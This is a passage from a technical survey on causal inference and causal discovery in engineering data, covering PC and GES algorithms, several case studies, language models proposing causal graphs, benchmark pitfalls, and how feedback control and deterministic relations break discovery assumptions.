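Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025) applied these ideas to the part of an automated car that detects objects in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*. A causal Bayesian network is a causal graph with a table of probabilities for each variable given its direct causes. The outcome they studied is a missed object.

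Gansch and colleagues begin with a small example of one camera, whose performance depends on the weather and on how much light an object gives off. Weather also affects the light, so it is a confounder. They ask how often the camera would miss an object if the light were set to high, written P(miss | do(light = high)), and adjust for weather to find out. Their probability tables imply that the camera misses 4.8 per cent of objects when the light happens to be high, compared with 5.5 per cent overall, so brightness looks helpful. But high light mostly occurs in sunshine, when the camera does well anyway. After adjusting for weather, the miss rate is 5.85 per cent for high light and 5.1 per cent for medium light. They then simulated a step that changes the brightness of the picture before the software analyses it. The miss rate rose from 5.5 to 5.66 per cent when they designed the step from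 the correlation, and fell to 5.39 per cent when they designed it from the causal calculation.

A larger example has two sensors with separate software, whose results another program fuses. Object size and occlusion (another object blocking the view) affect one sensor, while traffic density and distance affect the other. Traffic also causes occlusion. Cases where occlusion happened to be absent suggest that the overall miss rate would be 2.49 times lower if nothing ever blocked the view, but calculating the effect of the intervention gives a factor of 1.97. The first figure overstates the benefit of an unblocked view because scenes without occlusion also tend to have light traffic and large objects. For traffic density, which has no causes in the graph, both calculations give 4.64.

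The gains in the camera example are small. A more basic limitation is that the graph comes from expert knowledge and the probabilities do not come from a real perception system. The graph is therefore correct by construction, and the study shows what the calculation can do when the graph is correct. The calculation also needs only a simple part of do-calculus, because the model has no unrecorded confounders. Gansch and colleagues name validation on real data as the next step.

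They compare their network with a fault tree, a standard safety diagram that shows how basic failures combine to cause a system failure. A fault tree assumes that basic events are independent. If they are, P(Y | X = x) equals P(Y | do(X = x)) for every basic event X, so engineers can read the usual statistics as causal. The assumption fails in the perception example because traffic affects occlusion.

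### Why random assignment makes seeing equal to doing

An engineer can make the assumption true by choosing the values of X at random. In a structural causal model the outcome is Y = f(X, U), where U stands for everything else that affects Y. Setting X to x gives the distribution of f(x, U) across all units, while observing X = x gives it only across the units that had that value. The two distributions are the same if U has the same distribution in both groups, and random assignment ensures this because it does not depend on U. In the graph, a randomised X has no arrows pointing into it, and hence no back-door paths, so the exchange rule gives P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x).

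If the owners had tossed a coin to decide whether to coat each girder, about 250 girders in each kind of surroundings would have been coated. About 75 of the coated girders in harsh surroundings and 12 or 13 of those in mild surroundings would have corroded, or 17.5 per cent of all 500 coated girders. Among the bare girders, 30 per cent would have corroded. Comparing these two rates would have given the adjusted answer without anyone recording the surroundings.

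In a designed experiment, engineers also randomise the order of the runs. If they tested all the slow settings in the morning and all the fast ones in the afternoon, tool wear would be a confounder. A simulation with independently drawn random inputs is also an experiment, so a surrogate model trained on its runs can learn the effect of setting each input.

Selecting designs after the random draw can undo this independence. If the engineer varies a building's insulation and window size at random but then discards designs that exceed a cost limit, the two become associated among the remaining designs because cost is a collider.

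In experiments on working plants, people or machines may not follow the randomly assigned settings. Pearl discusses the same problem in clinical trials where patients do not take the assigned drug. If a plant randomises the target temperature of a furnace but operators override it when the product looks wrong, the temperature again depends on hidden causes. Comparing the randomly assigned targets still gives the effect of issuing a target, but estimating the effect of the temperature needs further assumptions, such as those that let the assigned target serve as an instrumental variable.

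## Where does the causal graph come from, and how often is it right?

Every calculation so far started from a given graph, and a wrong graph can make the answer wrong. An engineer can draw the graph from experience, derive it from physical equations, infer it from data with an algorithm, or ask a language model to propose it. Many projects combine these approaches. Where researchers knew the true graph, most methods found some of the arrows and missed or reversed others.

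### Experts and equations

An expert drawing a graph by hand asks, for each pair of variables, whether changing one would change the other if every other recorded variable stayed the same. The order of events determines the direction of many arrows. A designer chooses a beam's section before the beam is loaded and later inspected, so no arrow can run from the inspection to the section.

One of Naser's case studies uses only an expert's graph. In a hypothetical firm, 78 per cent of 349 beams strengthened with fibre-reinforced polymer improved, against 83 per cent of 367 beams treated with an older crack filler. Yet the new system did better in each of the firm's two branches. Naser reasons that the chief engineer favours the new system, and so adjusts for the engineer as a confounder, which gives rates of 83 per cent for the new system and 78 per cent for the old one. This reasoning justifies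 an arrow from the engineer to the choice of system. But adjustment matters only if the engineer, or the branch, also affects the outcome other than through that choice. Naser gives no reason for this second arrow, although the data support it, since 93 per cent of the beams with the new system improved in one branch and 73 per cent in the other.

Physical equations are a firmer source where they exist. For example, the formula for a steel beam's failure moment supports drawing arrows to that moment from the plastic modulus and the yield strength. An equation shows which quantities are linked but not always which way the arrow points. The same law relates a spring's force to its stretch whether a weight hangs from the spring or a machine pulls it to a set length, but the force causes the stretch in the first case and the stretch causes the force in the second.

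### What discovery algorithms assume

Causal discovery means inferring the graph, or part of it, from data. Most algorithms rely on three assumptions.

- The causal Markov condition: once an analyst holds a variable's direct causes fixed, the variable is independent of every other variable except its own effects.
- Faithfulness: the data contain no independences beyond those that d-separation implies for the graph.
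- Causal sufficiency: the data include every common cause of the recorded variables.

The Markov condition lets an algorithm turn a missing arrow into a prediction about data. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) note in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* that the condition holds automatically for any system that a structural causal model with independent noise describes correctly.

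Inferring a missing arrow from an independence in the data requires faithfulness, which fails when effects cancel exactly. Suppose that X₁ is pure noise, X₂ = X₁ + noise and X₃ = 2X₁ − X₂ + noise, where the noise terms are independent and each has variance 1. X₂ directly lowers X₃, but X₁ raises both, and the two influences cancel, leaving zero correlation between X₂ and X₃. If the noise follows the normal, bell-shaped distribution, X₂ and X₃ are then independent despite the arrow between them, so faithfulness fails. Kugler and colleagues use the same equations with noise that is not normal. Faithfulness then holds, because X₂ and X₃ still depend on each other in a way that correlation does not measure. An algorithm that relies on correlations would drop the real arrow in either case. Exact cancellation requires a coincidence, but near-cancellation is common, and more so in graphs with more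 variables and arrows. With limited data, a nearly cancelled effect looks the same as no effect. According to a result that Kugler and colleagues cite, faithfulness alone does not guarantee that any one sample size is large enough for every possible system.

Sufficiency fails whenever nobody has recorded a confounder. The next example shows what happens then.

### The PC algorithm on four variables

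The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, tests for independence and removes links. Consider a machine shop that sets cutting speed and coolant flow independently of each other and records the temperature and wear of the tool. Suppose that speed heats the tool, coolant cools it, and a hot tool wears faster. With invented numbers for a linear system, the correlations would be:

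| Pair | Correlation | Correlation with temperature held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and coolant | 0 | 0.56 |
| Speed and temperature | 0.60 | |
| Coolant and temperature | −0.60 | |
| Temperature and wear | 0.80 | |
| Speed and wear | 0.48 | 0 |
| Coolant and wear | −0.48 | 0 |

The algorithm receives only the data and proceeds as follows.

1. Link every pair of variables, which gives six links without arrowheads.
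2. Test each pair with nothing held fixed. Speed and coolant are independent, so remove their link.
3. Test each remaining pair with one other variable held fixed. Speed and wear become independent once temperature is fixed, and so do coolant and wear. Remove both links, and note that temperature separated each pair.
4. Test the remaining pairs with two variables held fixed. All three links survive: speed–temperature, coolant–temperature and temperature–wear.
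5. Look for colliders. Speed and coolant have no link to each other, but both have a link to temperature. They were independent without holding temperature fixed, so temperature must be their common effect. Draw speed → temperature ← coolant.
6. Orient what is left. If wear caused temperature, then temperature would be a collider between speed and wear, and holding it fixed would not have separated them. Draw temperature → wear.

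The algorithm recovers the true graph. In step 3, it used the Markov condition and faithfulness together to infer from the zero correlation between speed and wear that no direct arrow joins them.

Now suppose that the hardness of the metal affects both temperature and wear, and the shop has no record of it. Holding temperature fixed then opens the path speed → temperature ← hardness → wear, so speed and wear remain associated. Coolant and wear remain associated for the same reason. PC would therefore draw arrows from speed and coolant to wear, as if both wore the tool directly. Variants such as FCI allow for hidden common causes, but they leave the direction of many links undetermined.

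Correlations in real data are also never exactly zero, so PC uses a statistical test and removes a link when the correlation is small enough to be due to chance. With 100 parts and the usual 5 per cent threshold, it removes links with correlations below about 0.2, so the graph is likely to miss weak but real causes.

### Searching by score

Greedy equivalence search (GES) scores candidate graphs and looks for the best one. The usual score, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), rewards a graph for fitting the data and penalises it for every extra parameter. GES starts with no arrows, keeps adding the one that raises the score most until none helps, and then removes arrows as long as that raises the score.

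With records of 1,000 parts from the same machine shop, the score subtracts about 3.5 points for each arrow. Linking temperature and wear improves the fit by about 511 points, so the search adds that link first. Linking speed to temperature adds 223, and linking coolant to temperature would add the same amount at this stage. The third link, from coolant into temperature, adds 413, because speed and coolant together account for much more of the variation in temperature than either does alone. That gain appears only if both arrows point into temperature, so the score identifies the collider, as the independence tests did. An extra arrow from speed to wear would improve the fit by only about half a point on average, less than the 3.5-point penalty, so the search usually leaves it out.

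GES finds the right class of graphs if the data are unlimited and its assumptions hold. With limited data, it can stop at a graph that no single change improves, even though a better one exists. Kugler and colleagues report that checking every graph is feasible only up to about 30 variables.

### Graphs that the data cannot tell apart

Without the coolant records, PC would find that speed and wear are independent once temperature is fixed, but it could not determine the direction of the links. Three graphs imply exactly this independence: speed → temperature → wear, speed ← temperature ← wear, and speed ← temperature → wear. They form an equivalence class, a set of graphs that imply the same independences. In linear systems with normally distributed noise, they also receive the same BIC score. Two graphs belong to the same class when they have the same links and the same colliders between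 unlinked causes.

PC and GES therefore return a class of graphs, drawn as one graph in which some links have no arrowhead. The result is more useful when the class is small. A chain of 50 variables without colliders belongs to a class of 50 graphs, and the data cannot determine the direction of any link. An engineer can often shrink the class with a single fact, such as that nobody sets the cutting speed in response to wear.

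Some algorithms find the direction of causation by making further assumptions about the equations. DirectLiNGAM assumes linear effects and noise that is not normally distributed. Under these assumptions, regressing an effect on its cause leaves a residual that is independent of the cause, but regressing the cause on its effect leaves a residual that depends on the effect. This asymmetry disappears if the noise is normal, so the method can't determine the direction.

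### Steel beams and burning columns

Naser applied PC and FGES, a faster version of GES, to two structural problems, one of which has a known answer. For that problem, Naser calculated the moment capacity of every W-shaped steel section in the American Institute of Steel Construction's database by multiplying its plastic modulus by the yield strengths of two grades of steel. Given the columns for plastic modulus, yield strength and moment capacity, both algorithms returned the correct graph, plastic modulus → moment capacity ← yield strength, without an engineer setting any arrow.

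The test was easy because each section appears once with each grade, which makes plastic modulus and yield strength independent, the pattern that identifies a collider. The capacities also come from the formula, so the data contain no measurement error or hidden causes.

The other problem was the spalling of reinforced-concrete columns in fire. The data came from fire tests and included each column's width, share of steel reinforcement, concrete strength, concrete cover over the steel, load and whether it spalled. Naser ran each algorithm twice, first without constraints and then with spalling set as the outcome and no arrows allowed among the other variables.

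- Run freely, PC and FGES each produced a complete graph, but the two graphs disagreed.
- With the engineer's restrictions, PC linked cover, reinforcement, strength and width to spalling but could not settle every direction, and it found no link from load.
- With the same restrictions, FGES kept a single arrow, from cover to spalling.

Naser judged that the unrestricted run of PC came closest to what fire researchers already believe, and concluded that neither restricted graph was enough to explain spalling. An earlier machine-learning model of the same tests had ranked cover first, strength second and load last among five influences. The restricted graphs agree with that model on cover and on load's small influence, but this is weak support because all the methods used the same data.

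Naser preferred the graph made without restrictions, which is surprising because correct restrictions should improve a graph. One likely reason is that the restrictions were not quite correct. Designers choose stronger concrete for heavier loads, so the inputs share common causes even if none causes another. Naser also reports that two further algorithms found signs of hidden confounders, which PC and FGES assume do not exist. More fundamentally, the spalling graphs were judged by their agreement with existing opinion, which can expose an absurd graph but cannot show that a new arrow is right.

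### Fixing part of the graph with physics

Algorithms have less of the causal graph to find when physics already settles part of it. Kraus (2026), in *Physics-constrained differentiable causal discovery of constitutive mechanisms through boundary value problems*, applies this to material laws, the equations that give a material's stress from its deformation, temperature and history. Both heat and moisture soften a polymer. In ordinary weather, warm air tends to be dry, so a law fitted to outdoor data may attribute the softening to the wrong cause.

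Kraus fixes the arrows that mechanics guarantees, such as those from displacement to strain and from strain to stress, and requires forces to balance at every free point of the specimen. That leaves 13 candidate arrows. Ten run from temperature or moisture to a material property, such as stiffness or the strain at which damage starts. The other three link damage and slow, viscous deformation. A camera can measure how a specimen's surface moves, but the stress inside can't be measured, so the algorithm computes the stresses that each candidate law implies for the observed movement and scores the law by how well the forces balance. It then removes weak arrows and bars loops within a single time step.

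The data came from a simulated plate with a hole, for which eight of the 13 arrows were real. Kraus compared four tests in a natural climate, where temperature and moisture were correlated at −0.998, with four tests in a climate chamber that set them independently. The table shows how often the algorithm recovered exactly the right set of arrows.

| Error in measured movement | Natural climate | Climate chamber |
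|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 1 run | 1 of 1 run |
| About 0.01 pixel, typical of cameras | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| About 0.03 pixel | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

In the middle row, every natural-climate run missed the effect of moisture on the onset of damage. No chamber run confused temperature with moisture. These mistakes matter when the climate changes. Kraus used five models from each set of tests to predict the force on the plate. In hot, dry conditions like those in their training data, the natural-climate models were off by 3.6 per cent on average. In hot, humid conditions, their average error rose to 16.9 per cent, and in one case the error was 41.5 per cent. The chamber models stayed within 3.2 per cent in both conditions.

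The chamber result also depends on the cut-off for removing weak arrows. A higher cut-off would have given nine exact recoveries out of ten, and a lower one none, and an engineer without the true graph could not tell which to choose. A correct graph did not ensure correct numbers. In the runs that kept the arrow from damage to relaxation, its estimated strength averaged −5.0, while the true value was −2.0. Physics had fixed the direction of all ten climate arrows, so the algorithm mostly had to decide which arrows existed. Kraus calls this the simplest causal setting. It is also realistic for laboratories, which often know which factors could affect a material but not which factors actually do.

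### Testing arrows in a building

Buildings also allow interventions, because a control system can turn up the heating and record what follows. Ehsan, Xia and Ortiz (2025), in *GRID*, use such interventions to check a graph one arrow at a time. Their system collects proposed arrows from PC, a neural network called SAM and the language model GPT-3.5, and starts with those on which the three agree least. To test an arrow from humidity to energy use, for example, it changes the humidity and keeps the arrow if energy use shifts by more than a set amount in at least one of three trials. It then adds the results to the data with extra weight and repeats the cycle.

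Ehsan and colleagues tested GRID on a simulated room with five variables, versions of that room with sensor noise and hidden variables, records from more than 1,400 real buildings, a small office with real heaters and humidifiers, and a larger simulation of five connected zones. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of proposed arrows that are right) and recall (the share of true arrows found). A perfect graph scores 1.

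| Setting | PC alone | GPT-3.5 alone | Three sources combined, no interventions | GRID with interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated room | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| With sensor noise | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| With hidden variables | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Records of real buildings | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Real office | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Five-zone simulation | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

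Interventions improved the result in five of the six settings, but several features of the study inflate the perfect scores. GRID stops as soon as its graph matches the true one, which no building manager would know. Without that rule, it might have gone on to add or drop arrows. The true graphs are the researchers' own expert graphs. In the office, a formula computes occupant satisfaction from temperature, humidity and air quality, so some of the arrows that GRID found there are built into the definition of the outcome. Nobody could intervene in the real buildings, so the study used a model fitted to their records instead. Changing an input of that model shows what the model learned, which may be a correlation.

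The test also cannot separate direct from indirect causes, because intervening on one variable at a time reveals only its total effect. If warming a room lowers its humidity, and humidity affects energy use, then changing the temperature changes energy use even without a direct arrow between them. To establish a direct arrow, the system would also have to hold mediators such as humidity constant.

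### Arrows proposed by language models

GPT-3.5's score did not change when Ehsan and colleagues added noise or hidden variables to the simulated room, because it worked from the names and descriptions of the variables and not from the measurements. It proposed five arrows for that room and found two of the six true ones. GPT-3.5 is several generations old by late 2026, so current models would probably do better. Some of its errors may also reflect how the researchers drew the graph. Their basic graph has no arrow from temperature to humidity, while their extended graph includes one as established physics. A model that proposed this arrow for the simulated room would be marked wrong even though the arrow is physically correct.

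Language models appear to be better at judging the direction of a causal link than at judging whether the link exists. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery* (Tench and Demeester, 2026) cites research to this effect, along with evidence that human experts also tend to mistake correlation for causation. Judgments about direction complement data, which often show that two variables are linked but leave the direction open. Tench and Demeester therefore run eight discovery algorithms, combine their votes on which links exist, and consult an expert, human or machine, only when the votes are divided.

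On data without added noise, their method had a significantly better F1 score than PC in 18 of 26 settings and than GES in 27 of 28. The expert in these experiments was a program that looked up the true graph and gave the correct answer a fixed percentage of the time, so the experiments show how useful an expert of a given accuracy would be, but not how accurate a language model is. The method beat voting without an expert only if the expert did better than guessing. The seven test networks covered subjects such as lung disease, football results and property investment, and none described an engineered system.

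Language models' scores on well-known graphs are hard to interpret, because the graphs and the papers about them were probably in the models' training data. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) calls for new tests. Information can also leak through the prompt. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026), a language model's suggestions help to orient arrows within an equivalence class. The researchers prepared the variable descriptions from the true graph, and although they avoided stating any links, the descriptions may still contain clues to them. An engineer describing the variables of a new plant would have no such graph to work from.

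### Real devices with a known graph

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulations or from graphs based on expert opinion. *The Causal Chambers* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2024) describes two machines built to provide better evidence. One is a wind tunnel with two fans, a hatch, barometers, a microphone and a loudspeaker. The other is a light tunnel with a coloured lamp and two rotating polarisers, filters that pass more or less light depending on the angle between them. A computer sets the fans, lamp and filters, reads the sensors and can collect millions of measurements a day without supervision.

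Gamella and colleagues used physics to derive a causal graph for each chamber and checked it with randomised experiments. An arrow from X to Y means that setting X changes later measurements of Y. They warn that the graphs may lack arrows for effects too weak to detect, and that hidden confounders exist. For example, changes in the weather affect every barometer in the wind tunnel.

They ran three discovery algorithms on the chambers:

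- GES received 10,000 measurements from the light tunnel and returned a class of 12 graphs. It found the strong, roughly linear effects of the lamp's colours on the light sensors and on the electric current. It struggled with the polarisers and with the weak effects of small extra lights beside the sensors.
- UT-IGSP, which can use data from interventions, also received 1,000 measurements from each of several experiments on the light tunnel. It had the same successes and the same difficulties, even though Gamella and colleagues reported the settings that best matched the true graph.
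- PCMCI+, which analyses time series, received 10,000 measurements from the wind tunnel. It missed most of the arrows and did about as well as random guessing, although the data were of the kind for which its developers designed it.

The light that gets through the polarisers varies with the squared cosine of the angle between them, so it rises and falls as one of them turns. Over a full turn, the correlation between angle and brightness is about zero, so a method that scores linear relations misses the effect. An engineer who plotted the measurements would see it at once.

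Later methods do better on the light tunnel. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Additive Models with Optimization and Statistical Guarantees* (2025) allows curved effects and recovered an eight-variable version of the graph with fewer errors than its competitors, using 200 to 800 measurements. But one of the eight variables was the difference between the two filter angles, the quantity in the physical law. Someone who knew optics had already done the hardest part by choosing that variable. *CDFM* (2026) reports strong results on two light-tunnel tasks from a neural network trained entirely on simulated causal systems.

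The chambers are small and clean compared with a factory. Gamella and colleagues describe them as a sanity check and say that success on them may not carry over to larger systems. Failure is more informative, since an algorithm that can't detect the effect of a polariser in a chamber is unlikely to work on a worn gearbox.

### Why success on simulated data can mislead

Researchers usually test causal discovery algorithms on simulated data because that is the only way to know the true graph for certain. Even well-known real datasets can have disputed graphs. One standard test uses measurements of 11 proteins and lipids in human immune cells, and *Residual-Based Causal Discovery via Pretrained In-Context Quantile Regression* (2026) notes that several researchers have challenged its accepted graph.

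Simulated data can accidentally reveal the causal graph. Suppose X₁ is noise, X₂ is X₁ plus noise, and X₃ is X₂ plus noise, where each noise term has variance 1. The variances are 1, 2 and 3, because each variable adds its own noise to that of its causes. Sorting the variables by variance gives the causal order, and regressing each one on those before it gives the arrows. Kugler and colleagues explain that commonly used simulations have this property, and that the well-known algorithm NOTEARS implicitly exploits it.

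In engineering data the variance depends on the units. A beam's deflection has a variance a million times larger in millimetres than in metres, so an algorithm that relies on variance could reverse an arrow when someone changes the units. Kugler and colleagues cite some evidence that the pattern occurs in real data, and they ask why researchers treat it as a flaw to remove instead of an assumption to examine. An engineer could consider the assumption for variables that share a unit, such as temperatures along a pipe, but it makes no sense between a temperature and a pressure.

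Which algorithm performs best also depends on the type of graph in the test. Kugler and colleagues simulated systems of 50 variables with 1,000 observations each. When the arrows were placed at random, the equivalence classes were small. FLOP, a score-based algorithm that cannot tell graphs in the same class apart, outperformed DirectLiNGAM, even though the data met DirectLiNGAM's assumptions. On chains without colliders, FLOP found the right links but could only guess their directions, and DirectLiNGAM did better. A production line with sequential stages resembles a chain more than a random graph, so an engineer who relied on the random-graph results would choose the wrong algorithm.

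*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the same instability on a larger scale. It tested algorithms on 1,200 simulated systems, some random, some based on real operations and some on scientific formulas, and on real datasets with published graphs. The best algorithm often changed from one group to the next. Networks such as CDFM, which learn from large collections of simulated systems, are also hard to evaluate, because a high score may mean that the test resembled the training data. Any public test can also end up in the training data of the next network.

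Gamella and colleagues saw a similar gap in another task, finding a formula from data. When they simulated the polariser law with random noise, their chosen method returned the correct formula in all five runs. On measurements from the real light tunnel, it returned a different formula each time, although all five fitted the data about equally well.

### What counts as a small error

Most of these studies score a graph by its structural Hamming distance, the number of arrows one would have to add, delete or reverse to turn it into the true graph. In the machine shop, a graph with temperature → wear reversed has a distance of 1, and so does a graph whose only error is an extra arrow from speed to wear. The reversed arrow would lead the engineer to conclude that cooling the tool does not make it last longer. The extra arrow would not cause this mistake, because an analyst who allows for a direct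 effect of speed would estimate it as about zero.

Kugler and colleagues therefore also use a measure closer to what an engineer needs, which counts the cause-and-effect pairs for which the learned graph would give an invalid adjustment set. They show that the choice of measure can change which algorithm ranks first.

They argue that no shared standard exists for deciding which assumptions are reasonable, and that benchmark designers make this decision implicitly when they choose the graphs, noise and sample sizes. Their main proposal is that developers should weaken each assumption step by step until a method fails, and publish the point at which it failed. An engineer could then compare that point with what is known about the plant. Kraus's study partly does this by varying both the measurement error and the correlation between temperature and moisture, and reporting the levels at which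 recovery fails.

### The graph as a hypothesis

Defenders of causal discovery reply that an algorithm's graph was never meant to be final, only to suggest which experiments to run. By this standard, a graph with several wrong arrows can still be valuable if it narrows hundreds of possible experiments to a dozen. Zhang, Van den Broeck and Wang (2026), in *Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints*, apply this idea by keeping a large collection of graphs, weighted by how well each fits the data, instead of choosing one. A scientist can then ask which graphs would explain an unusually large effect of one variable on another. The method gives the probability of an effect that large and the paths that most often carry it, which are candidates for a follow-up experiment. Zhang and colleagues checked the method on simulated linear systems of up to 32 variables and applied it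 to the immune-cell data. It still assumes that no confounder is missing.

The reply is persuasive where experiments are easy to run, as in a simulator, a climate chamber or an office with a controllable heater. It helps much less with collapsed bridges or burned columns, where each test destroys a specimen or is impossible. Testing also leaves some errors in the graph. In the largest simulation that Ehsan and colleagues tried, a fifth of the arrows in GRID's final graph were wrong, and almost half of the true arrows were missing.

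Missing arrows are harder to detect than false ones. An experiment can expose a false arrow because the graph shows which arrows to test, but GRID tests only arrows that at least one of its three sources has proposed. An engineer who treats a graph as a hypothesis therefore also needs to intervene on some pairs of variables that have no arrow between them.

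## Which assumptions do engineering data break?

A thermostat or pressure regulator holds a quantity steady by cancelling disturbances, which can erase the statistical relationship between a real cause and its effect. Control loops are therefore one reason to test pairs of variables that have no arrow between them in a causal graph. Exact formulas, design codes and the way plants keep their records break other assumptions.

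### A thermostat can hide the effect of its heater

Let T be how far a room is from its set temperature, in degrees. A disturbance D, such as a change in the weather, would move the room by D degrees if the heater did not respond. The heater's output U, counted in degrees of warming above or below its usual level, moves the room back:

- T = D + U
- U = −gD

Raising U by one raises T by one, so the true effect of the heater is +1. If g = 1, the heater cancels the weather exactly and T is always 0. Because T never varies, it shows no correlation with U, and the heater seems to have no effect on the room. If g = 0.9, then T = 0.1D and U = −0.9D. Regressing T on U then gives a slope of 0.1 / −0.9 = −0.11, so the heater seems to cool the room.

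A real thermostat senses the room temperature, not the weather. The rule U = −9T produces the same records as g = 0.9, and solving it for T gives the regression line, T = −U/9. The analyst has therefore estimated the inverse of the thermostat's rule and learned nothing about how heat warms the room.

Faithfulness is a reasonable assumption in most systems because effects cancel exactly only by coincidence, but a controller is designed to cancel them. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) simulates a controller that keeps adjusting its output until the error disappears. The output and the controlled variable had a correlation of 0.002, although they affect each other directly. The disturbance and the output had a correlation of −0.999, although the disturbance affects the output only through the controlled variable. Given similar records from a heated room, the PC algorithm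 would remove the temperature's links to both the weather and the heater in its first round of tests, leaving only a link between the weather and the heater.

When Kennaway also varied the set value at random, the output had a correlation of 0.72 with the controlled variable and −0.72 with the disturbance, while the controlled variable and the disturbance remained uncorrelated. From these correlations, PC would infer a collider, temperature → heater ← weather. The thermostat does make temperature affect the heater, but the graph omits the effects of the heater and the weather on temperature. *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems* (Blom and Mooij, 2021) shows that the same thing can happen in any system that returns to its original state after a lasting disturbance, including a model of signalling between proteins in a cell.

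A simulated plant that neutralises acid gave similar results. In *Constraint- and Score-Based Nonlinear Granger Causality Discovery with Kernels* (2026), two algorithms consistently found the controllers' links but rarely or never found some effects inside the process. Those effects were tiny compared with the tendency of the tank's level and acidity to stay near their previous values. An engineer would have learned mostly about the control software, which the plant's documents already describe.

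Kennaway concludes that no method that relies on faithfulness can work on control systems. Results in Ziletti (2026), *A Synthetic Benchmark for Target-Centric Causal Discovery in Industrial Processes*, seem to contradict this. The benchmark simulates batch plants and tests how well algorithms find the direct causes of a target such as product quality. Putting one of those causes under control barely changed the results of three of the stronger methods. But the controlled variable still follows a recipe that raises and lowers it in every batch, and Ziletti removes the control valve and the disturbance from the candidate causes. A plant that runs at one constant setting is closer to Kennaway's case. Gamella and colleagues built a version of their wind tunnel in which a controller drives the fans to hold the pressure steady, so researchers can also test algorithms on a physical control loop.

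### Adding a test signal

The standard remedy is to add a random signal r to the heater's output, so that U = −9T + r. The signal can serve as an instrument because it is independent of the weather and affects the room only through the heater. Solving the two equations gives T = 0.1D + 0.1r and U = 0.1r − 0.9D. The signal therefore changes T and U by the same amount, so its covariance with T divided by its covariance with U is 1, the true effect of U on T.

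Adding the signal does not fix the old regression. If r varies as much as the weather, the slope is still −0.10. Desai, Parimi and Singh (2026), in *Feedback, condensation and induced confounding*, found the same problem in a simulated loop of two variables, where the true effect was also +1. Regression gave −0.125 before they added a signal and +0.035 afterwards, while using the signal as an instrument gave 0.990. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) uses the same idea and does not require knowing the controller's rule.

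Test signals can interfere with normal operation. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025) describes a sugar mill for which no adequate physical model exists. Its engineers needed "quite disruptive" signals to overcome the natural variation in the cane, and they threw away a significant part of the data. A heated office is easier to test, because its occupants may not notice random half-degree changes in the thermostat setting.

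Forcing the controlled variable itself to a value is harder, because the controller counteracts the change. In Kennaway's example, a candle placed next to a thermostat warms the sensor, so the heating turns down and the rest of the room gets colder.

### Causal graphs with loops

The thermostat also breaks the assumption that a causal graph has no loops, since the heater affects the temperature and the temperature affects the heater. An analyst can remove the loop by giving each variable a separate copy for each moment. The temperature at 12:00 then affects the heater at 12:01, which affects the temperature at 12:02. Ziletti's simulated plants work this way. This approach requires data recorded at least as fast as the loop acts.

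The alternative is to keep the loop and treat the equations as describing where the system settles. For do(U = 2), the analyst still deletes the thermostat's equation and gets T = D + 2. Desai and colleagues explain that this approach is legitimate if the equations in the loop have exactly one solution for each disturbance. A thermostat wired backwards, with the rule U = T, would give T = D + T, which has no solution unless D is zero.

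An equilibrium model does not show whether the system reaches equilibrium. Desai and colleagues simulated a digital controller and raised its gain, which sets how strongly it reacts, from 1 to 1.49. The equilibrium stayed the same, but the variance rose from 1.33 to 50.3, and at 1.5 the loop became unstable. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, describes the equilibrium model as a compressed version of a process. Such a model may be enough to predict a building's annual energy use, but not how warm a room will be in an hour.

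The equilibrium also shows which measurement is worth recording. A controller that keeps adjusting until the error is zero always brings the room to the set temperature, whatever the condition of the building. Desai and colleagues therefore advise measuring the controller's effort instead of the room temperature. A draughty window raises the heater's output but does not change the average room temperature.

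### Variables that a formula ties together

A building's volume is its floor area times its height. Suppose the heating load depends only on volume, plus noise. Given the volume, area and height add no information about the load, so the PC algorithm removes their links to it. Given the area and height, volume cannot vary, so PC also removes the link between volume and the load, leaving the load with no causes. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) describes the same failure in a chain of three variables, where the exact relation creates an independence that the true graph does not imply.

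The formula also breaks positivity. No building can have a larger volume with the same area and height, so the effect of volume with both held fixed is undefined.

The simplest remedy is to leave the calculated variable out of the search. *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks* (2025) lists methods for removing such variables from a graph without losing information. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) reviews other algorithms that add tests to detect exact relations, but these still return only a class of graphs. *Inferring deterministic causal relations* (2012) describes a way to find the direction of an exact relation by assuming that the cause's distribution has no special connection to the formula. This method is unnecessary for volume, because its definition already gives the direction.

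Sensor averages cause the same problem. Suppose a controller responds to the mean of four room sensors. The four readings add nothing to a prediction of the heater's output if the mean is known, and the mean adds nothing if the readings are known. In any causal graph, these two facts would imply that the heater is unrelated to all five variables, which is false. *Factored space models* (2024) uses a similar example to show that sometimes no graph matches the independences in the data. The engineer has to include either the sensors or their mean in the graph, but not both.

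### Combinations that a design code forbids

Suppose a design code turned the link between load and concrete strength in Naser's fire tests into a rule by requiring a strength of at least 40 megapascals for columns that carry more than 2,000 kilonewtons. Records of real buildings would then contain no heavily loaded columns of weak concrete, so we could not learn from them how such a column behaves.

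A regression would still produce an estimate by extending the trend from lightly loaded columns. If heavy loads make weak concrete spall much more often, that estimate could be badly wrong. A table of load against strength would show the gap before anyone fits a model. The engineer can then compare only combinations that occur, such as 40 and 60 megapascals under heavy load, or use a physical model to go beyond them. A laboratory can also test columns that building codes prohibit.

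### Causes that nobody recorded

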